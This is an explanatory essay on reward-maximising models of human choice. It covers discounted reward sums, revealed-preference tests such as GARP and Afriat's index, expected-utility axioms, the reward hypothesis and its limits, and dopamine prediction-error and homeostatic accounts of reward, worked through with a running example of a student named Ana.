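# Reward-maximising models of human decision-making: prediction, explanation and justification

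## What does it mean to say that a person maximises reward?

Reward-maximising models of human decision-making treat a person as choosing whichever available action brings the largest total of some numerical quantity. Economists usually call this quantity utility, while neuroscientists and computer scientists more often call it reward. Economists use the models to forecast spending and saving, neuroscientists to interpret brain recordings, and computer scientists to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. People have argued about these models since they were first proposed, partly because "people maximise reward" can mean that a formula fits what people do, that something in their heads works roughly as the formula describes, or that they are choosing as they should.

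### The parts of the model

The most common vocabulary today comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn good behaviour by interacting with its surroundings. In a hypothetical example, Ana has a free evening and can rest, see a friend, or study for an exam.

Ana's *state* is the situation she is in, including everything relevant to her choice. She is tired, the friend is in town, and the exam is close. Her *actions* are the things she can do in that state. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always study before an exam" or "study on seven such evenings out of ten". The *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action, and in the model, Ana accumulates these numbers over time. Resting brings her 4 this evening. Seeing the friend brings 5, of which 1 is bodily (they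 eat well) and 4 is social. Studying is unpleasant and brings −1 this evening, but it brings 8 one period later, when she passes the exam. The numbers are made up for the example, which assumes that no option has any further consequences.

The last ingredient is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which the model multiplies a reward for each period of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 8 in the next period counts as 7.2 now; if γ is 0.5, it counts as 4. Putting the parts together gives the quantity that Ana maximises, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

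V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here s is the state she starts from, r₀ is the reward she gets now, r₁ the reward one period later, and so on. The E stands for an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the policy she follows. V(s) is the *value* of the state under that policy. Similarly, the value of an action is the total future reward that Ana can expect if she takes it. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) treats choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of an older principle, maximising expected utility. Some researchers conjecture that every goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

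| Option | Reward now | Reward one period later | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| See the friend | 5 (bodily 1, social 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Study | −1 | 8 | 6.2 | 3 |

When γ is 0.9, studying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so Ana studies. When γ is 0.5, studying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3, less than even resting, and she sees the friend. Her choice switches at γ = 0.75, where −1 + 8γ equals 5.

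Studying has the lowest immediate reward of the three options but, for the patient Ana, the highest value. Julia Haas gives a similar example in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. In general, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. Studying takes Ana to the state of being prepared, which is worth 8 when the exam comes.

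Suppose Ana is no longer certain of passing, but gives herself a chance of 0.8, with nothing to gain if she fails. Even at the patient discount factor, studying is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 = 4.76, which is less than the option with her friend is worth. Doubt and impatience both enter the sum as multipliers on a later reward. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the whole interaction ends before the next step, which has nothing to do with impatience. He adds that a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when there is no last period. For example, a reward of 1 in every period for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when it is 0.5.

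A constant γ also means that Ana would rank the same three options in the same order a week in advance, because each value shrinks by the same factor. The model therefore predicts that if she plans on Monday to study on Friday, she will still want to study when Friday arrives, unless she has learnt something new in between.

### Reward, utility, preference, pleasure and welfare

In ordinary speech, people often use these words interchangeably, and much of the trouble with reward-maximising models starts there. Here, *reward* means the number that a reward function assigns. The term doesn't imply selfishness, since Ana's 4 for company may represent her concern about a lonely friend. A *reward signal* is a physical event in the brain that drives learning, and the activity of dopamine neurons is the best-known candidate. Ana may or may not be trying to obtain this signal.

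A *preference* ranks one option above another, as when Ana prefers seeing the friend to resting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective evaluations, whereas some economists define them by people's choices and call them revealed preferences.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to a preference ranking. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She then numbers the lines in any way she likes, so long as higher lines get higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function. Utility in this sense is "not something people seek or accumulate". If Jill picks a banana over an apple, she does so because she prefers it, and the banana's higher number records that preference rather than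 an amount of utility the banana contains.

*Pleasure* is a feeling with an intensity and a duration. *Welfare* is how well Ana's life goes for her, and people disagree about what that consists in. Much of economics works with the satisfaction of preferences, and Hausman describes the aim of normative economics as helping people move up their own preference rankings. Pearce (2022), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, objects that welfare economics that leaves out the experience of feelings resembles the television comedy *Seinfeld*, "a show about nothing".

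When we give Ana a reward function, we claim much more about her than that she can rank her options, because the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. At γ = 0.5 she ranks the friend first, rest second and study third. Utilities of 5, 4 and 3 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Rewards inside a discounted sum can't be changed so freely. If the reward for passing the exam falls from 8 to 6 and the others stay the same, the order of the separate rewards doesn't change, but at γ = 0.9 studying now comes to −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, and Ana goes out with her friend instead. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to every reward in every period, would not change her choice, but most other changes could. Economists call a scale of this kind *cardinal*, meaning that the sizes of the differences carry information, and they call a scale that records only order *ordinal*.

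### From Bentham to reinforcement learning

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had described most of the formula in words by 1789. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he made the value of a pleasure or pain depend on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, which correspond to the size of r, the sum over periods, the expectation and the discount factor. He judged an act by adding up the pleasures it produces, including later ones, and subtracting the pains. Jevons adopted Bentham's list in *The theory of political economy*, where he set out to treat pleasure and pain as magnitudes. In the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto and others showed that economists could do much of their work with rankings alone, so utility no longer had to measure feeling. Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum to economics in its present form in 1937, though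 Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that he was looking for a way to measure utility and developed a theory of choice over time along the way. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms ranks the gambles by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average. The sizes of these utilities reflect an attitude to risk and need not match the strength of any feeling. Reinforcement learning then combined the mathematics of sequential decisions, which Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s, with an older psychology of trial and error in animals. It added an account of how an agent could learn the values from experience.

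Samuelson doubted that his own sum described people. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises it, because it makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on what the person consumes at that moment. Fievet gives the example of a dinner where the value of the first dish depends on whether a second is coming. Reinforcement learning models can partly fix this by including more in the state. If Ana enjoys an evening with the friend less when she also saw him yesterday, then yesterday's visit can be made part of today's state so that the reward function takes account of it. Hausman similarly says that he has no preference between coffee and beer as such, only between coffee and beer with breakfast, or between coffee and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. But a modeller who may redescribe the situation at will can make almost any behaviour look consistent.

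### Predicting, explaining and justifying

Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure both "point out what we ought to do" and determine what we will do, so he used them both as the standard of right and wrong and as the causes of action. Economists have dropped pleasure from the theory but kept some of this double use. Hausman observes that the theory of rational choice is primarily a normative theory of how one ought to choose, and becomes a theory of actual behaviour once one adds the hypothesis that people are more or less rational. Chemistry has no comparable theory of how molecules ought to behave. Because the same equations are used to describe how people choose and how they ought to choose, it is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for the other.

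Suppose a modeller gives Ana the rewards in the table and a γ of 0.9, forecasts that she will study, and turns out to be right. The weakest claim the modeller could make is that the model *predicts* what she does, and one correct forecast isn't enough to support even that. If the modeller chose 0.9 because Ana studied last night, the model's fit to last night is no evidence for it. The modeller needs to test the model on choices that weren't used to set the numbers, preferably in changed circumstances. For example, if the friend turns up with concert tickets and the outing is now worth 7, the model predicts that Ana will go. The model should also predict better than a simple rule, such as that she will do whatever she did last time. The claim that the model predicts her choices doesn't depend on whether Ana weighs anything up in her head. Economists have traditionally asked only that people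 choose *as if* they were maximising. Haas contrasts this position with neuroeconomics, whose central idea is that the brain actually assigns values to the options.

A model *explains* Ana's choice if she makes it because of something the model describes. Correct forecasts do not establish this, because different causes can produce the same choice. An impatient Ana, with γ at 0.5 and no doubt about passing the exam if she studies, sees her friend. So does a patient Ana, with γ at 0.9, who gives herself a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies. An observer can tell them apart only by intervening. If both become convinced that studying guarantees a pass, the patient Ana switches to studying, which is now worth 6.2 to her, while the impatient one still goes out. A third Ana sees this friend every Thursday out of habit and might go whatever anyone told her about the exam. Evidence for an explanation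 therefore has to come from changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour follows, or from finding the process itself, perhaps in the brain. An explanation must also be informative. Hausman points out that if economists could say nothing about where preferences come from, they would explain every choice by saying that the agent preferred it. Dividing Ana's 5 into a bodily 1 and a social 4 is more informative, because it implies that if the friend cancels and she eats out alone, the outing is worth 1, and the impatient Ana will stay at home and rest.

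To say that the model *justifies* her choice is to say that it shows she ought to study. This requires an argument that whatever the rewards stand for really counts in favour of acting, and that 0.9 is a reasonable weight to give to the future. Better predictions do not provide that argument. Suppose the model that best fits Ana assigns a reward of 9 to an evening at the slot machines. Even if it predicts her perfectly and a neuroscientist finds each of its quantities in her brain, her sister can still sensibly ask whether she should go. What Ana should do is also a separate question from what is best for her, since she might have good reason to spend the evening with a sick friend even if she would have a worse time.

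A reward-maximising model can also give good advice when its prediction fails. If Ana endorses the numbers in the table on reflection, with γ at 0.9, but goes out with the friend anyway, the forecast was wrong, though the advice to study may still have been good. Hausman compares such cases to mistakes in arithmetic, which people make all the time without anyone concluding that the rules of arithmetic are at fault.

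## When can a set of choices be described as maximising something?

To test whether people maximise something, it helps to know what behaviour would show that they don't. Economists worked this out for shopping in the 1960s by requiring one utility function to fit a person's purchases at many different prices. More recently, reinforcement learning researchers found the conditions under which choices can be described as maximising rewards that add up over time.

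### Consistent shopping

Suppose Ana buys apples and rolls, and an observer records the prices and her purchases on each trip. If she buys bundle x at prices p when bundle y would have cost the same or less (p·y ≤ p·x), economists say that she has directly *revealed* x to be preferred to y. If she also reveals y to be preferred to z, she has indirectly revealed x to be preferred to z, and such chains can be of any length. Her purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if, whenever she has revealed x to be preferred to y, directly or indirectly, she never buys y on a trip when x costs strictly less.

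She could break it in two shopping trips. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a roll costs 2, and she buys one apple and two rolls. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one roll.

| | Cost of 1 apple and 2 rolls | Cost of 2 apples and 1 roll |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 5 (she buys this) | 4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 (she buys this) |

On Monday Ana could have bought Tuesday's bundle for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on another apple. If more food is always better for her, Monday's bundle must have the higher utility. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's bundle for 4 and still bought an extra roll, so Tuesday's bundle must have the higher utility. No increasing utility function can satisfy both conditions. We require the function to be increasing because one that gave every bundle the same utility would make Ana indifferent between them, and so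 would fit any purchases, including these.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also enough. Any finite record of purchases that satisfies it could have come from someone maximising a continuous, increasing utility function. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, set out the theorem in its modern form. Such a function exists exactly when one can find, for every trip t, a number φₜ and a positive number λₜ such that

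φₛ ≤ φₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.

Roughly, φₜ is the utility of what Ana bought on trip t, and λₜ is the extra utility she would have got from one more unit of money that day. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. For Monday and Tuesday, they are φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive.

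GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase is enough to fail it, so Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly someone fails. It counts x as revealed at least as good as y only if y cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent on x. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. Ana spent 5 on each bundle when she could have bought the other for 4. At any e above 0.8, 5e is more than 4 and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, 5e equals 4 and she could be indifferent between the bundles, so her index is 0.8.

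Polisson and Quah explain such a score in terms of wasted money. Under some utility function, Ana never overspent by materially more than 20%. But under every well-behaved utility function, there was at least one trip on which she could have saved nearly 20% and been just as well off. The index therefore describes her worst trip, not her average one. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also equal 1 even though GARP fails, if two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose Ana buys an apple and a roll when each costs 1, so two apples would also have cost 2. Later the price of apples rises to 2, and she buys two of them for 4, although an apple and a roll would have cost 3. This breaks GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so her score is still 1.

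### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested whether the choices of 1,182 adults satisfied GARP. The adults came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed each round. They knew that only one of the accounts, picked at random with equal chances, would count. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid 25 cents for each point in the account that counted. The points in the two accounts correspond to Ana's apples and rolls.

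Silverman (2015), one of the experimenters, reported a mean index of 0.881 and a median of 0.930. A quarter of the participants were almost perfectly consistent, scoring 0.998 or more, but a tenth were far from it, scoring 0.676 or less. Among people with similar incomes, education and occupations, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. This suggests the test measures something about how people decide outside the experiment, though it doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer.

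High scores are weaker evidence of maximising than they seem. A participant who ignores the exchange rate and always puts equal points in both accounts satisfies GARP perfectly, because someone maximising the smaller of the two amounts would make the same choices. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may handle a complex problem with a simple rule, in which case their choices may not reveal their real preference ordering. Low scores are also ambiguous, since they can come from slips of the mouse, rules of thumb, or a point of comparison that shifts between rounds.

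Outside the laboratory, results vary widely. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, used barcode scans of everything that 1,664 Danish households bought in 2015 and found a mean index of 0.5084. Two earlier studies of scanner data reported 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the gap to the number of observations. They had about 129 shopping days per household, whereas the earlier studies had 24 or 26 monthly totals, and each added observation is another chance to violate GARP. The earlier studies also merged products into a few categories, which may have averaged the violations away.

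The index reflects a household's worst day in the year, so it doesn't support Crawford and Pless's conclusion that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. The data also lack 98% of the prices on any given day, because a household buys about eight products on a typical trip and nearly 490 different ones over the year. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a random draw from the prices they had recorded for that product, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the scores. Some of the violations may come from the drawn prices, and others from changing needs. For example, a household violates GARP if it runs out of towels and replaces them on a day when towels cost 2 and soap costs 1, and does the same with soap on a day when the prices are reversed.

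Crawford and Pless accept that someone who optimises perfectly could still produce a violation if their preferences change. They reply that if the scores were an artefact of the data, they would not vary with people's feelings, but households that reported more stress, anxiety and money worries scored higher. This argument is reasonable, but the relationship is weak, since feelings, habits and demographics together account for about a tenth of the variation. The Dutch experiment is better evidence because the experimenters knew every price. It supports only the modest conclusion that most people come fairly close to maximising some utility function on simple, repeated choices.

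### What gambles add

A utility function that passes Afriat's test is still only ordinal. For the impatient Ana's ranking of friend, rest and study, the numbers 5, 4 and 3 are no better than 100, 2 and 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to tell such scales apart by asking about lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed four things about a person's preferences:

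- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, when she gets C otherwise in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks A above B and B above C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

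They proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them and assigns every lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

Continuity guarantees that some gamble between the evening with her friend and studying is exactly as good to Ana as resting, and this gamble can be used to measure the utility of resting. On a scale where the evening with her friend has a utility of 1 and studying has a utility of 0, resting has a utility of 0.5 if the gamble is a fair coin toss. This matches the spacing of 5, 4 and 3. If her utilities were 100, 2 and 1, she would give up a certain rest for any such gamble with a better than 1 in 99 chance of seeing her friend.

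Independence has always been the most disputed of the four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not yet shown the result. If it landed on the side that gives C, Ana's choice makes no difference, and if it landed on the other side, she would rather have A. People nevertheless violate independence in well-known experiments. Choi and colleagues did not test independence. Their participants chose among gambles, but GARP requires only that some increasing utility function fit the choices, and that function need not be an expected utility. Polisson and Quah note that researchers can compute Afriat's index for expected utility alone. Because this allows a narrower class of functions, nobody can score higher on it than on the original index.

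### From one utility to a sum of rewards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a number to a whole course of events, whereas a reward function assigns one to each step. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that the step-by-step numbers are always enough. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

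Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what must be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, the hypothesis is true almost by definition, because the reward for each step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. However, the reward for tonight's dinner may depend on everything Ana has ever done, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning models use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

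To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, let t be a step that could come before either, and write t·A for t followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

The equation means that putting the same step in front of two futures shrinks the difference in utility between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues state this as indifference between two gambles, to avoid assuming a utility function in advance. If B is the empty future, in which nothing more happens, and its utility is set to zero, the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. This rule gave Ana's options their values. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov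 reward function and a discount factor represent them in this way. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so the single γ in Ana's model is a further restriction.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach similar results through axioms of increasing strength. If what has already happened never changes how Ana ranks her possible futures, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes every multiplier at 1, so the rewards are simply added up. An even stronger assumption is that only the starting and final states matter. This suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where the judges mark the whole performance.

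Sensible goals can fail these conditions. Suppose Ana's parents live apart, she is free on Tuesday and Thursday, and she wants to see each of them once, in either order. Let her reward depend only on the day and on whom she visits. If seeing her mother and then her father earns a higher total reward than seeing her mother twice, seeing her father on Thursday must earn more than seeing her mother on Thursday. But if seeing her father and then her mother earns a higher total reward than seeing her father twice, the reverse must be true. No reward function can satisfy both requirements. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a general theorem of this kind from 2021, which says that in any finite environment there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward function can reproduce.

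The problem again disappears if Thursday's state includes Tuesday's visit. But each addition to the state gives the modeller more freedom, and once the state contains the chooser's whole history, the claim that she maximises a sum of rewards adds nothing to the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues also point out that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so experiments in which people choose inconsistently do not refute the reward hypothesis. This is a fair defence of a thesis about goals, but it also means that the thesis alone predicts very little about what anyone will do.

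### The triviality problem

Suppose Ana always takes the same action in the same state. If she receives a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other, her behaviour earns the highest possible reward at every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give this construction and conclude that the reward hypothesis is true if a goal is simply a fixed way of behaving. The construction works equally well whether Ana studies every night or gambles every night, so the statement that she maximises some reward does not, on its own, rule out any fixed pattern of behaviour.

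The claim that Ana maximises reward starts to rule out some behaviour once the modeller has to keep the same reward function while her options change. When the friend turns up with concert tickets, Ana is in a new state, and the rule of 1 and −1 assigns no rewards there until she has chosen. A reward for company and music, set beforehand, predicts what she will do. Afriat's test similarly rules out some patterns of purchases because it requires one utility function for all the shopping trips, since a separate function for each trip would fit any purchases.

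The modeller can also limit what the reward may depend on. Afriat's theorem rules out some sets of choices only because it assumes that more goods are better. Similarly, a reward function for Ana could depend on food, company and exam results, but not on the mere fact that she chose something. Two evenings that are alike in those respects must then bring her the same reward.

We can learn more from how Ana ranks the options she doesn't take. If she studies every evening, the rule of 1 and −1 makes seeing the friend and resting equally bad. If she would rather see the friend than rest, the rule is wrong, even though it fits everything she has done. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore start from preferences over all behaviours, rather than from the best behaviour alone.

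The construction also requires Ana to make the same choice every time she is in the same situation. If she studies on seven such evenings out of ten, no reward function makes that mixture strictly better than every alternative, because in the standard model some non-random policy always does at least as well. The modeller can assume that she is indifferent between studying and not studying, which doesn't explain why she studies on seven evenings in particular, or can add an assumption about how often she errs.

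### Goals that resist a single number

Even with these restrictions, the theory assumes that Ana can compare any two things. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that this rules out some goals that people seem to have. They ask how one would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or happiness and justice, on the same scale. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass.

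Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose Ana can't decide between a job abroad and moving home to look after her father. If she were indifferent, an extra ten euros in salary would make her prefer the job. If she still can't decide, no utility function can describe her preferences, because it would have to assign the job the same number as moving home, with or without the ten euros, but also assign the better-paid job a higher number than the same job without them.

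*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends the objection to all living things. It notes that no single scale can rank the organisms evolution produces, such as grass and grasshoppers, and concludes that no scalar reward can represent the goal of surviving and reproducing. This argument is less convincing, because a grasshopper or a person could have complete preferences even if nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. The paper also describes survival as a matter of doing well enough, but sorting outcomes into good enough and not good enough still ranks them completely, though coarsely.

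A defender of reward functions can reply that Ana will end up doing something, since staying put and putting off the decision are options too. A record of her choices therefore never contains a gap where a comparison failed, and assuming completeness does little harm in a model meant only to predict her. The assumption becomes a problem when someone treats the resulting ranking as what she really prefers, which depends on the disputed question of what preferences are. A modeller can also drop the axiom. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, without completeness, a utility function can still give a higher number to whichever option she does prefer, although a higher number no longer implies that she has a preference.

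Other goals allow comparison but not trade-offs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. A very large penalty doesn't capture this. If a fatal accident reduces Ana's reward by a million units, a one-in-two-million chance of it lowers her expected reward by only 0.5, so she will accept that chance to see her friend, which is worth 1 more than resting. If she instead gives safety absolute priority, she violates continuity, because no probability of an accident is small enough to make her indifferent between seeing her friend and resting safely. Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that people who satisfy the other three axioms still maximise something, but it may be a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. The first number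 on Ana's list is her chance of staying safe, and the reward matters only when two options are equally safe. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's result to decisions made step by step.

Strict priority has two weaknesses as a description of people. First, over any finite set of options, a large enough penalty produces exactly the same choices, so no one could tell from a finite record of Ana's behaviour that she refuses all trade-offs. Second, hardly anyone lives this way. If Ana put safety before everything, she would never cross a road to see her friend when staying at home was even slightly safer. Many of the values that people call absolute are probably just weighted very heavily.

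Goals that include a limit raise a different difficulty, because they can violate independence. Suppose Ana wants the most pleasant evening that keeps her chance of failing an exam at 10% or less. The chance is 20% if she goes out and 10% if she studies, so she plans to study. She then learns that her plan will go ahead only if a coin lands heads. On tails, a power cut will keep her at home and the university will pass everyone. This halves both chances of failing, so going out is now within her limit and she plans to do that instead. Independence forbids the switch, because the coin adds the same possibility to both plans. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits of this kind can fall outside the reward hypothesis. This may be a reason to doubt the limit, since on heads Ana faces the same evening and exam as before. She could answer that she meant to limit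 her overall risk, which the coin has reduced.

Abel and colleagues propose only that modellers who use reward functions be clear about the assumptions these involve. Abel and Ho list about a dozen other ways of representing goals, including ordered lists of rewards, rewards with limits, and logical formulas about what must happen and when. Most can express goals that a Markov reward cannot. Markov rewards are unusually easy to compute with, which is a good reason to use them but not evidence that people's goals take that form.

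## What plays the part of reward in a human being?

So far, Ana's rewards have been numbers in a table. A computer program that learns to play a video game does receive such numbers, because its designers feed it the score through a separate input. Ana receives only sensations. When she eats with her friend, she tastes the food and hears him talk, but she gets no separate signal that the meal is worth 1 and the company 4. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), call this the reward paradox. Since the world doesn't supply rewards, an animal that uses them must work them out from what it senses and from its own condition. For example, a hamburger is worth a lot to someone who is hungry, less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and perhaps nothing to a committed vegetarian.

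A modeller can handle this formally by adding hunger, nerves and moral convictions to Ana's state. That keeps the mathematics consistent but leaves open what in Ana turns a hamburger and an empty stomach into a quantity.

### Learning from errors in prediction

The best-known evidence comes from research on learning. Ana can't know in advance that an evening of study is worth 6.2. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, is a method for reaching such values by trial and error. After each step the learner computes

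δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Here V̂(s) is her estimate of the value of the situation she has just left, r is the reward she received, and V̂(s′) is her estimate for the situation she is in now. δ is the *reward prediction error*, which is positive when things turn out better than she expected and negative when they turn out worse. She then adds some fraction of δ to V̂(s).

Suppose Ana starts with all her estimates at 0, γ is 0.9, and she corrects each estimate by half the error. She studies for her first exam, and the unpleasant evening, a reward of −1, lowers her estimate of studying to −0.5. Then she passes, which brings a reward of 8 when she expected nothing, so her estimate of being prepared rises to 4. When she studies for the second exam, the reward for the evening is still −1, but she now values being prepared at 4. The error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 = 3.1, and her estimate of studying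 rises to 1.05. If she keeps studying and passing, the two estimates approach 6.2 and 8, and the errors shrink toward zero. She never has to remember the whole sequence from studying to exam result, because she corrects the estimate for each step when she reaches the next one.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry this error. They drew on recordings from monkeys that had learnt to expect fruit juice after a light came on.

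| Situation | Activity when the light comes on | Activity when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | (no light) | Burst |
| Light, then juice as expected | Burst | No change |
| Light, then no juice | Burst | Drop below the normal rate |

Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in this way. The drop came more than a second after the light, when nothing around the monkey had changed, so it must have depended on an expectation about when the juice was due. The neurons also responded alike to juice and to a small piece of apple, as one would expect if they carry a single quantity. This doesn't show that the brain puts all goods on a common scale.

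Dopamine neurons don't react to juice that the monkey fully expects, so their activity matches δ rather than r. This is evidence against treating dopamine as the brain's reward. In the model that Schultz and colleagues propose, the neurons also receive a measure of r from elsewhere, but the model doesn't cover how the brain arrives at that measure.

### What later experiments changed

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Researchers have found it in several species and with several recording methods. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* describes a similar shift in people's brain potentials, from feedback to the cues that predict it.

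The recordings from the 1990s showed only that dopamine activity goes along with learning. Later experimenters tested whether it causes learning, using an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learnt that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons during such training, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other groups found that briefly silencing the neurons has the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

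Some later findings fit the standard model less well. Many dopamine neurons don't carry reward prediction errors at all, and the error signals are clearest in the neurons that connect the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the model predicts no error. Theorists can account for this rise by assuming that value increases more and more steeply as the reward gets closer. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* finds that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum signals an error based on only part of what the animal has learnt to predict.

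Learning that involves no reward poses a more serious challenge. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning to predict neutral cues, before any of the cues had been paired with a reward. The release tracked errors in predicting these cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. Dopamine may therefore signal errors in predicting what will happen next, whether or not the event matters to the animal. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD account substantially or to abandon it. There is very strong evidence that animals learn from prediction errors, but weaker evidence that those errors always concern a single quantity called reward.

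### Reward as the repair of a deficit

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a definition of r itself. The body works best when its temperature, glucose level and so on are close to certain *set points*. Keramati and Gutkin treat each of these variables as one dimension of a space, so that the body's condition is a point H and its ideal condition another point, H*. The *drive* D is the distance between them, and the reward from an outcome that changes the body's condition by K is the resulting fall in drive:

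r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose we measure distance in the ordinary (Euclidean) way, and Ana is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of warmth. Her distance from the ideal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal that removes the whole food deficit leaves her at a distance of 4, so its reward is 1. If she had already been warm, the same meal would have taken her from 3 to 0, and its reward would have been 3. The theory therefore predicts that having one need makes satisfying another less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

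While Ana is cold, the formula also makes each successive bite less rewarding. Three equal portions of the meal are worth 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. But if hunger is her only deficit, each portion is worth exactly 1, which is hard to believe. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this result with a more general measure of distance. The drawback is that its two adjustable exponents make the theory easier to fit to data.

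This definition of reward also avoids the triviality problem, because an experimenter can measure an animal's glucose or temperature before seeing what it chooses.

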